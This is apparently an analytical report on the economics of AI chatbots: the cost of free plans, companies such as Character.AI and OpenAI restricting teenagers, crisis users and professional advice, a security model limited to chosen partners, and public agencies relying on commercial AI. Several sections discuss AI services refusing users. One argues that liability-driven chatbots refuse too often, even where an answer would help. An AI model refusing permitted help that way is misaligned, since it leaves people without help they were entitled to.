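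The sums are probably small. In January 2026 OpenAI put health care at more than 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages. At $1.70 per user per year, 5 per cent is 8.5 cents. That is a weak reason to discourage people from asking about their health, and welcoming them makes commercial sense because someone who gets useful advice about a rash is likely to come back. OpenAI has built a health section into ChatGPT.

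The rule against ads beside medical questions could also change. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as a condition of the test and says the company will "expand responsibly as safeguards mature". Such ads would help pay for the answers, but they would also let drug companies and clinics reach people when they are frightened. Most users are probably better off without them, even if the answers are unprofitable.

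### How long free service may last

Microsoft, which owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's losses reduced its own profit by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. This implies that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in that quarter.

Free text chat can't account for most of that. At $1.70 each, a billion users would cost $1.7 billion a year, and closing the free plan would also mean giving up the advertising revenue and future subscribers. This conclusion would hold even if the estimate were several times too low. A shortage of computing capacity is a more serious threat to the free plan, because a chip that is answering free questions can't serve a paying customer at the same time.

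Recent cuts have mostly affected subscribers who use agents. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the use of outside agent tools on its paid plans to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) suggested that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions might not survive agents, which can use computing power far faster than a person typing can. In August, Android Authority reported, OpenAI brought back five-hour limits for Plus subscribers, partly to manage its computing load.

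On November 24 OpenAI began combining the separate Chat and Work allowances into one, starting with a small group of Pro subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*, reports that OpenAI expects most subscribers to notice no difference but says a small fraction of the heaviest users may run out sooner. The change is due to reach Plus and Business subscribers in December, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*. Quick "Instant" chat stays unlimited, as Sakshi Post's *OpenAI Changes ChatGPT Usage Rules* (2026) notes.

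Limits have loosened as well as tightened. In October OpenAI doubled the agent allowance on two of its Pro plans and cancelled a cut it had announced for the third. Together, the changes suggest that companies are rationing agents but can still give away text. If capacity became scarcer, free users would probably lose their small agent allowances, or get a weaker model, well before they lost the chatbot.

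Competition could eventually work against the free plan too. To the extent that OpenAI's business customers pay for its free users, a rival that sells mainly to businesses can charge less, as MCI could undercut AT&T. The burden of $1.7 billion is about 4 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which looks too small to matter much at present, though it would matter more if free users came to expect agents.

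No law requires OpenAI to keep a free plan, though some people have proposed such a rule. OpenAI tells free users on its help page that the model and the limits "can change over time". Google has already ended a free offer of its own. It introduced unlimited free photo storage in 2015, attracted more than a billion users, and ended the offer for new photos in June 2021. Google had to give notice but did not need permission, whereas AT&T needed permission to give up its landline duty in California.

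## Users and uses that AI companies turn away or restrict

Some chatbot users are expensive because serving them is risky, even if their messages cost no more to process than anyone else's. A teenager or a person in crisis may come to harm, and the family may sue. A company that wants to prevent this needs staff to supervise conversations. Similar worries apply to medical and legal advice, and to models that are good at breaking into computers. Companies have responded by refusing some users, giving others a restricted version, and offering some of their most capable models only to selected customers.

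When an AI company refuses a user or a use, it may be dumping, which means turning away people it could have helped and leaving someone else to look after them. The refusal may also prevent harm, in which case nobody should offer the service, not even a public provider. The company saves money either way, so the saving doesn't show which kind of refusal it is. Better evidence is whether the people it turned away ended up better or worse off, and who had to serve them instead.

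### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that users create. Former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and it became popular with teenagers. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide minutes after exchanging messages with one of its characters. His mother sued the company that October. Two Texas families also sued, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

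In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18 by November 25. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit in stages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. In a January 2026 complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that this was not a complete ban and that other harmful features remained. That month Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the families' lawsuits, while similar cases against OpenAI continued (Fortune, 2026).

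Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The company at first proposed to sell the chat histories along with the platform. The opening offer was $10 million in cash from a one-day-old company, with no restriction on how the buyer could use the data (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court at least to keep children's conversations out of the sale.

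The same buyer won the auction on different terms, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the new owner will not receive accounts or data belonging to anyone under 18, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8. The states had asked for the children's conversations to be left out to protect their privacy, though from the result alone this looks like dumping, since the buyer takes the adults and leaves the riskiest users behind.

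### Why Character.AI cut teenagers off

The company presented the 2025 change as a safety measure and called its steps "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Even Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, called the change a good first step but warned that a sudden cut-off could hurt teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. Jain also warned that the features that made them dependent were still there for adults.

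Character.AI's bankruptcy papers show that it badly needed to save money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It blamed legal costs for part of its trouble, but it also told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

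Risky users alone therefore didn't ruin Character.AI. Computing costs also don't explain why it cut off teenagers in particular, because adults on the free service kept their access and presumably cost about as much to serve. Teenagers differed in the risk of harm and of lawsuits. These two risks usually rise together, so the company's choice is consistent with trying to avoid either one.

A company's motive is easier to infer when reducing legal risk and preventing harm would lead to different decisions. A company is probably managing its legal risk if it keeps a profitable feature that hurts people who are unlikely to sue, whereas giving up a profitable feature before anyone sues probably shows concern about the harm. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access after the lawsuits began and left the same features open to adults, which suggests it was managing legal risk. The decision may still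 have been good for teenagers, even if the motive was selfish.

### People in crisis on ChatGPT

OpenAI continues to serve users who are in crisis. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts this to 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million users ChatGPT had at the time. With a billion users, the same rate would give 1.5 million. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group that partly overlaps with the first.

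These figures are very uncertain, as OpenAI warns, because it is hard to count something so rare. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 users are at risk in a given week and that the detection software finds them all. If it also wrongly flags just one in 2,000 of the others, it adds about 50 false alarms, so the estimate rises to 0.15 per cent and a third of the people counted are not at risk. The software also misses some people who are at risk, which lowers the estimate. The figures do not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since its hundreds of millions of users will include many who already were.

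OpenAI trains its models to recognise distress and direct people to crisis lines, and it moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so what counts as a correct answer is partly a matter of opinion.

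OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards have failed to block some of ChatGPT's answers, usually because the software underestimated how serious the content was. Human reviewers could catch some of these failures, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up.

Proper supervision would be expensive per person but affordable for OpenAI. If reviewers earning $30 an hour spent five minutes a week on each of the 1.2 million users, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff, and cost about $156 million a year. Each review would cost $2.50, more than a year of text chat for an average user, which costs roughly $1.70. The total would be only about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Real costs would be higher, since trained staff earn more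 and some cases need hours of attention.

Lawsuits could cost more than supervision. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, as the company prepared to go public. A family can sue over what a chatbot told someone who later died, but would find it very hard to sue over a conversation the company refused to have. A company that cares only about liability will therefore refuse too often, including when an answer would have helped.

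### Age checks and a separate version for teenagers

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or who seems to be under 18, to a restricted version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). This version leaves out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents can link their accounts, control a study mode and receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

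OpenAI guesses a user's age from their stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active, and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* explains that an adult the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie. Persona, an outside company, checks the selfie or identity document and deletes it within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Someone who doesn't want to send a selfie has to accept the restricted version, which puts a small part of the burden of protecting children on adults.

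The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the new teen version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" in October 2026. The institute, which is part of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but when testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen accounts newly linked to parents' accounts, the parents' accounts received no alerts. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

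OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A Reuters report, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), gives both sides. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis may get no alerts for the first few hours, which may be when they most need them.

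If the alerts don't work, OpenAI is skimping, because it accepts risky users without fully providing the supervision it promises. Removing romantic language is not skimping, because a teenager probably loses nothing worth having.

### Where people turn instead

Some people whom chatbots turn away are entitled to help from a public service. American emergency rooms must see anyone who arrives suicidal, and the national crisis line, 988, takes calls, texts and chats from everyone. School counsellors are each responsible for more than 370 pupils on average, although their professional association recommends 250. Outside an emergency, a teenager who is lonely or anxious may have no right to help.

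Turning these users away could add substantially to the demand on public services. The 988 line received more than 16 million contacts in its first three years, or a little over 100,000 a week. If one in eight of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users were American, that would be 150,000 people a week. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one person may call 988 several times and many people whom OpenAI counts would never call. Still, if OpenAI refused these users and a fifth of the Americans among them contacted 988 once a week, the line's contacts would rise by nearly a third.

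No published study seems to have measured such a shift. A survey published in 2025 by Ryan McBain and colleagues found that about 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, but it did not ask what they would have done without one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She already had professional care, so her case shows how a chatbot can keep a problem hidden from clinicians. If that is common, turning such users away might lead more of them to ask clinicians for help and still be good for them.

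Character.AI's cut-off would make a good natural experiment because it took effect on a known date and applied to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds. Researchers could compare the two groups' calls to crisis lines and emergency visits for self-harm before and after November 2025. More calls from the younger group and no fall in self-harm would suggest dumping, while less self-harm would suggest that the cut-off prevented harm. The effect may be too small to detect, because many of the 2.1 million accounts were probably inactive and some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. A California law will help a little by requiring companion chatbot companies, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

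It also matters whether a safe version of the service is possible. In a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is weak evidence, because the students were judging their own past and there was no comparison group. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. The symptoms of participants with depression fell by about half on average. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which is the expensive part of providing such a service.

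The Dartmouth result makes it hard to argue that nobody should offer mental health support by chatbot. The case against unsupervised romantic companions for children is much stronger. In 2025 Illinois banned all companies from offering AI therapy but still let licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling. A general ban like this prevents a company from passing its risky users to a less careful rival, but it also stops a careful company from offering something like Therabot to people on a waiting list.

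### Medical, legal and benefits advice

Companies restrict professional advice mostly through their usage policies, the rules that customers accept. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, Anthropic's of September 2025 and Google's of December 2024 all address such advice. Google's warning about advice is in its separate terms for AI services.

| Company | Medical and legal advice | Decisions about benefits |
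|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved | No automated decisions about essential government services without human review |
| Anthropic | Businesses that offer it to consumers must have a qualified professional review it and must disclose the use of AI | The same rule, if the decision has legal implications |
| Google | Users should not rely on answers as professional advice | No automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as social welfare without human supervision |

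In practice these rules turn few people away. After OpenAI published its version, a rumour spread that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health or law. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work, denied it and said the model's behaviour had not changed. ChatGPT has continued to answer medical questions. So the companies still serve these users while trying to avoid liability for the answers. If a patient follows bad advice, the company can point to a rule against relying on it.

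Courts may not accept that argument. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a case she had settled. If such claims succeed, companies may start to refuse legal questions in earnest. People who cannot pay a lawyer would lose the most. In a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Legal aid offices have no general duty to take civil cases, so most people a chatbot refused would probably get no help.

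A refusal protects these people only if the chatbot's advice would be worse than what they would otherwise get. Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults read a scenario about a patient and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the whole scenario directly. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The chatbot users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers.

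The trial used models from 2024, and current ones are much better, so its numbers are out of date, but its design is still the right one. A company that refuses users is dumping them if people do better with a current chatbot than on their own, and protecting them if they do worse. Similar trials would also have to cover benefits claims, where rules vary by place and a wrong answer can cost someone a month's rent.

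### Insurers and AI liability

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to nearly any use of AI by the policyholder. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them then.

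The insurers' main worry is that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not the same mistake at 10,000 companies. Car insurance works because most drivers don't crash on the same day, but a faulty model may give the same bad advice to every clinic that uses it.

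This affects small organisations more than large ones. A big hospital chain can set money aside for claims or negotiate its own cover, while a small clinic usually buys a standard policy and may discover the exclusion only when a patient sues. The AI companies also have trouble finding enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources disputed that figure as too high, but all of them agreed that the cover would not be nearly enough for a series of very large claims.

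Insurers may exclude an activity because it is too dangerous for anyone to insure, or only because they lack the data to set a price. Specialist firms such as Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, have sold cover for chatbot errors since 2025. The general exclusions will look like dumping if these firms can insure careful clinics at a modest price for several years without large losses, and justified if the firms lose money or withdraw. Either way, a public hospital that uses AI without cover pays for mistakes out of its own budget.

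### Frontier models for chosen customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its reason was that the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair them before attackers had similar tools.

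Eleven other organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that look after open-source software, and open-source maintainers could apply to join. No hospital, town or utility was among the named partners. Some may have received access since, but the programme was for organisations that make important software, not for those that only use it, such as small hospitals.

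That choice has a sensible basis. A rural hospital has no staff to search an operating system for flaws and could not fix any it found, whereas Microsoft can fix a flaw for every hospital that installs the update. A single supplier can also matter more than any one hospital. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, disrupted hospitals and pharmacies throughout the United States.

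However, the hospital benefits only if it installs the update, and many small hospitals and water utilities run old equipment that they cannot easily update or replace. They also have their own programs and settings, which no large software company will check for them. When attackers obtain a model as capable as Mythos Preview, these organisations will have to defend themselves, and they must keep the wards open and the water running whatever it costs. The restriction could therefore add to the residual obligation.

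OpenAI has tried a less selective method. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer limits on security work, and offered it to people who could prove their identity and that they worked in cyber defence. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A town's only security specialist could in principle qualify, but would have to know about the programme and have time to use it.

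Companies may limit a release for reasons other than safety. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once their free allowance ran out, five times as much as Anthropic's leading public model at the time. A company short of chips might restrict such a model even if it were harmless. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis in October 2026, while only selected users had access. The restriction may have been a safety measure or an ordinary trial with favoured customers before a wider launch.

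The stated safety reason is more convincing for Mythos Preview than it would be for most products, because the danger is to third parties. A criminal could use the model to break into hospitals, which would mostly harm other people, whereas a teenager turned away by Character.AI may personally lose or benefit. Anthropic also gave up revenue by not selling the model widely, unless it lacked the computing capacity to do so.

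The list of admitted customers would help to tell the motives apart. A water utility scanning its own systems poses little more danger than a bank does, so if companies admit banks but refuse utilities that can handle the tool safely, they are probably selecting customers by size or budget. The timing of a wider release would also help. If companies widen access once safeguards work, that supports the safety explanation, but if they widen it as soon as more chips arrive, the constraint was probably capacity. To judge whether small organisations lost out, researchers would need to know how quickly those organisations install the resulting repairs, and whether attacks on them rise compared with attacks on the organisations that had early access.

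## Public agencies that keep the duty while companies own the AI

A public agency can end up with a residual obligation even if no AI company turns anyone away. A weather service has to warn everyone about floods, and a school district has to teach every child, whoever owns the software the agency uses. If the company that owns it sells the profitable uses to private customers, raises the agency's price or goes out of business, the agency still has to provide the service.

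### Who pays for a weather forecast

Public bodies launch most weather satellites and balloons, run large forecasting models and issue warnings to everyone. Private firms mostly turn the results into products for particular customers, such as a wind forecast for an energy company, a frost alert for a farm or a flood-risk score for an insurer. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) calls the public work "upstream" and the tailored products "downstream". It cites earlier surveys that found 371 providers of climate services in the European Union, with public institutions dominating upstream and private firms concentrated downstream.

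AI has made weather forecasting much cheaper, but not weather observation. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast model could produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, and it beat the leading conventional model on about 90 per cent of the measures tested. DeepMind trained it on 39 years of weather records compiled by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund. Each new forecast also needs data on current weather, which comes largely from public observations. The satellite division of America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) alone costs well over $1 billion a year.

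When companies own the AI and public agencies keep the duty, the companies are mostly not cream-skimming in the old sense. The US National Weather Service, for example, gives its forecasts away, so a firm that sells forecasts to farms takes no revenue from it. Letting one more firm copy the data costs almost nothing, and the public would need the satellites for flood warnings anyway.

Britain's Met Office is more exposed to competition from AI firms because it earns part of its income from commercial customers. In 2018 the BBC gave its forecasting contract to a private company, MeteoGroup, while the Met Office kept issuing severe weather warnings. The BBC and the Met Office announced a new partnership in 2025. But if AI firms won many such customers, taxpayers would have to pay more for the same observations and warnings.

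Better forecasts could also help insurers skim. Larosa and colleagues warn that large insurers may build up private information about climate risk. An insurer that knows which houses are likely to flood can refuse to cover them, and their owners may then turn to a provider of last resort, such as Florida's state-created Citizens Property Insurance. The cost would fall on a different public body from the one that paid for the weather data.

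### How Larosa and colleagues scored the risks

Larosa and colleagues scored 72 possible risks and opportunities of using AI in climate services. They considered political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors separately for data, models and infrastructure, both upstream and downstream. Four assessors, apparently the paper's four authors, rated each from 1 to 4. A risk rated 1 is a nuisance that is cheap to repair, while one rated 4 would permanently destroy a service.

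Political factors had the highest average scores among both risks (3.00) and opportunities (3.13). The political risks include private ownership of critical computing and pressure to restrict climate data for security reasons, while the main opportunity is European AI models under democratic control. Among downstream economic risks, dependence on companies' closed models scored 3.25 and unclear liability for AI errors scored 3.00. Larosa and colleagues also worry that companies will build detailed risk tools for banks and insurers before building any for poor communities that need to prepare for floods.

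The scores are too unreliable to rank these dangers. The assessors differed by two or more points on a four-point scale for 42 of the 72 items. Their agreement was 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By the standard the paper cites, even tentative conclusions need at least 0.667. But Larosa and colleagues say the average of the four scores is moderately reliable, and they call the study exploratory.

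One of the study's main findings is that economics is the only area where downstream risks outweigh opportunities. But the gap is only a quarter of a point, while the assessors' scores for a typical item had a standard deviation of three-quarters of a point. The study is more useful as a list of things that could go wrong, and it does not measure what any public forecaster has lost.

### Open models from public forecasters

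Public forecasters now have their own AI models. In February 2025 ECMWF began running one called AIFS alongside its conventional model. ECMWF says AIFS is up to 20 per cent better on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF publishes the weights, so a country without a supercomputer can run the model too.

NOAA followed in December 2025 with a global model it made by retraining Google's GraphCast on the agency's own data. The new model produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3 per cent of the computing that NOAA's conventional model needs. Here the agency benefited from private research because Google had published GraphCast.

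Open models make it much harder for a company to use control of the basic forecast to force terms on a weather service. They also limit what private firms can charge, since a customer can get a good general forecast for free and needs to pay only for the tailoring. But weather services still need money for satellites and for the staff who decide when to issue a warning.

Downstream services still depend on a few companies. Larosa and colleagues point out that the leading private climate-analytics firms run on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and that many services use commercial language models to explain the results. Publicly built language models could eventually offer an alternative to the commercial ones.

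### Near-free licences for American agencies

Few agencies outside weather forecasting have a comparable model of their own, so they mostly buy access to commercial chatbots. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced three such deals. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency.

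| Company | Offer in 2025 | Terms by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50 per cent off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40 per cent off usage charges |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 28, 2027 |

OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Google has extended its 47-cent price twice, most recently in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*), although its reseller had told customers that Google would start charging per user once the offer ended.

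GSA credits its AI deals with saving $1.4 billion and giving about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is about $400 per employee. GSA presumably measured the savings against the companies' normal prices, so the figure overstates the benefit if agencies would have bought fewer licences at those prices.

Paying by usage can cost much more than the old offers. Suppose an office worker uses 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens with Claude in a month. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the April 2026 price of Anthropic's leading public model, this would cost $15, or $9 after the discount. An agency with 10,000 such workers would pay about $1.1 million a year. If 500 of them used agents and 50 times as many tokens, the bill would rise to about $3.7 million, with nearly three-quarters of it coming from those 500 people.

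This makes budgets hard to plan, as analysts note in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). GSA advises agencies to set usage limits, but an agency that reaches its limit still has to answer the public afterward.

### Whether low entry prices create dependence

Ask Sage, a competitor that helps organisations use AI from different companies, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals within weeks, arguing among other things that the deals would lock agencies in (Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025). The deals went ahead. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, similarly argues in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) that staff build their habits and projects around a chatbot while it is nearly free, so the agency has less bargaining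 power when the price goes up. Federal purchasing rules already warn against suppliers that bid below cost to win contracts.

The best evidence of dependence comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which gave Claude to its staff in December 2025. In October 2026, as the $1 deal was ending, HHS said it planned to buy Claude without competitive bidding until it could hold a proper competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summaries. Tillipman told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). Other chatbots can also draft and summarise, so the obstacle was probably the difficulty of switching.

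Yet part of the same department had already begun to switch. The Food and Drug Administration's internal chatbot, Elsa, used Claude until early 2026, when the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government during a dispute with the Pentagon. The agency then started moving Elsa to Gemini. Switching may be easier when an agency owns the chatbot its staff use and rents only the model behind it.

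A higher price doesn't by itself show that an agency is trapped, because $1 never covered the cost. Stronger evidence would be existing customers paying more than new ones, which doesn't seem to be happening so far. OpenAI's new discount is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies, and Google still charges pennies. Agencies probably now depend on having some chatbot, but only weakly on a particular one. That could change if fewer companies compete for the next round of deals.

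### Estonia's school programme

Estonia has tried to keep more control over the AI it buys. Its AI Leap programme, funded by the state and private donors, has brought a learning app to nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, but according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the education ministry and university researchers helped adapt it. The app asks students questions instead of just giving answers, and OpenAI does not train its models on their conversations.

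By March 2026, about two months after the national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of them used the app each week, according to Apolitical. The programme had planned for about 20,000 students in its first year, so fewer than one in five of the planned number were using the app weekly. There were no results on learning yet. Estonian schools could therefore probably have managed without the app at that point. The programme is expanding across general and vocational education this school year (Eurydice), which will make it harder for schools to stop using the app.

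### Duties an agency cannot contract out

A public agency can pay a company to do much of its work, but the agency usually stays legally responsible for the result.

| Duty | What the agency must still do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Explain why it refused or cut a benefit | Enough information to check how the tool reached a result |
| Appeals | Have a person reconsider the case | A way to override the tool |
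| Records | Keep the evidence behind each decision | Logs that the agency can copy and store |
| Access | Serve people who cannot use the tool | Versions for disabled people and speakers of other languages |
| Continuity | Keep the service running if the supplier leaves | Notice, usable data and help with the move |

A company's trade secrets can conflict with a public agency's duty to give reasons for its decisions. Houston's school district used to judge teachers partly by scores from a private company, SAS, which kept its method secret. Neither the teachers nor the district could check whether the scores were right. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take the district to trial over whether it had denied them due process. The district, not SAS, had to defend the lawsuit, and it later settled.

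Appeals need staff who understand the cases. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, welfare offices in the United States have had to offer a hearing before they stop someone's payments. If an AI tool handles all the routine claims for several years, an office may have few people left who know the rules well enough to correct its mistakes.

Serving people who can't use an AI tool costs more per person once everyone else has switched to it, just as a half-empty last bus costs more per rider. Suppose a benefits phone line costs $1 million a year to keep open plus $5 per call. At 200,000 calls a year, the average cost is $10 a call. If a chatbot takes over 150,000 of those calls, the line costs $1.25 million. The agency saves $750,000 before paying for the chatbot, but each remaining call costs $25. A manager who looks only at the cost per call might close the line, even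 though the agency is better off overall and the remaining callers need it most.

Federal contracts often protect agencies' public duties poorly. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, lists gaps such as weak exit rights, poor transparency and too little authority to test the tools. The General Services Administration (GSA) has drafted a contract clause to fix them, but Tillipman thinks it overreaches by adding political conditions and giving the government too much control over suppliers.

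### When the supplier fails

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a chatbot meant to answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages. AllHere, a small company, built it under a $6 million deal. Three months later AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. LAist reported that the district removed the chatbot because nobody at the company could supervise it, though the rest of the platform stayed available.

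The district had already paid AllHere $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud two months later. A whistleblower had also raised concerns about how the company handled student data. Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino report in *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (2026) that the district's superintendent resigned in June 2026 after an FBI search related to the contract, but that he denies wrongdoing and prosecutors have not charged him.

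The harm to pupils was probably small, because Ed was new and the teachers and office staff who had answered these questions before were still there. The National Weather Service had less to fall back on when it lost an AI tool. In late 2023 it began replacing manual translation of its forecasts and warnings with software from the company Lilt. The contract lapsed on April 1, 2025, and automatic translation into Spanish, Chinese and other languages stopped for about four weeks. Floods and tornadoes struck several states during that time, and many warnings went out only in English, according to Grist. Some sites still had no translations a week after the planned restart.

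The agency let that contract lapse, so Lilt was not to blame. Nobody seems to have measured whether the lapse hurt anyone. The old system of manual translation was not a good alternative, since the agency had called it unsustainable. But the agency needed a reserve, such as a second supplier or a few translators for the most urgent warnings.

Suppliers may also change a product without the agency noticing. MagicSchool, an education company, withdrew its chatbot Raina from students in January 2026 over fears that children would form unhealthy attachments to it. Nearly two weeks later, the head of technology at a school district in Bend, Oregon, was still defending Raina to angry parents, unaware that students no longer had access to it (OPB's *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot*, 2026).

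### What commercial tools have improved

These problems have to be weighed against the benefits, because an agency that refuses commercial tools may give people a slower or worse service. Much of the evidence for the benefits comes from users' own estimates. OpenAI reports that university educators in Slovakia say ChatGPT saves them around five hours a week. In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. But Britain's Department for Business and Trade, evaluating its own Copilot trial, found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

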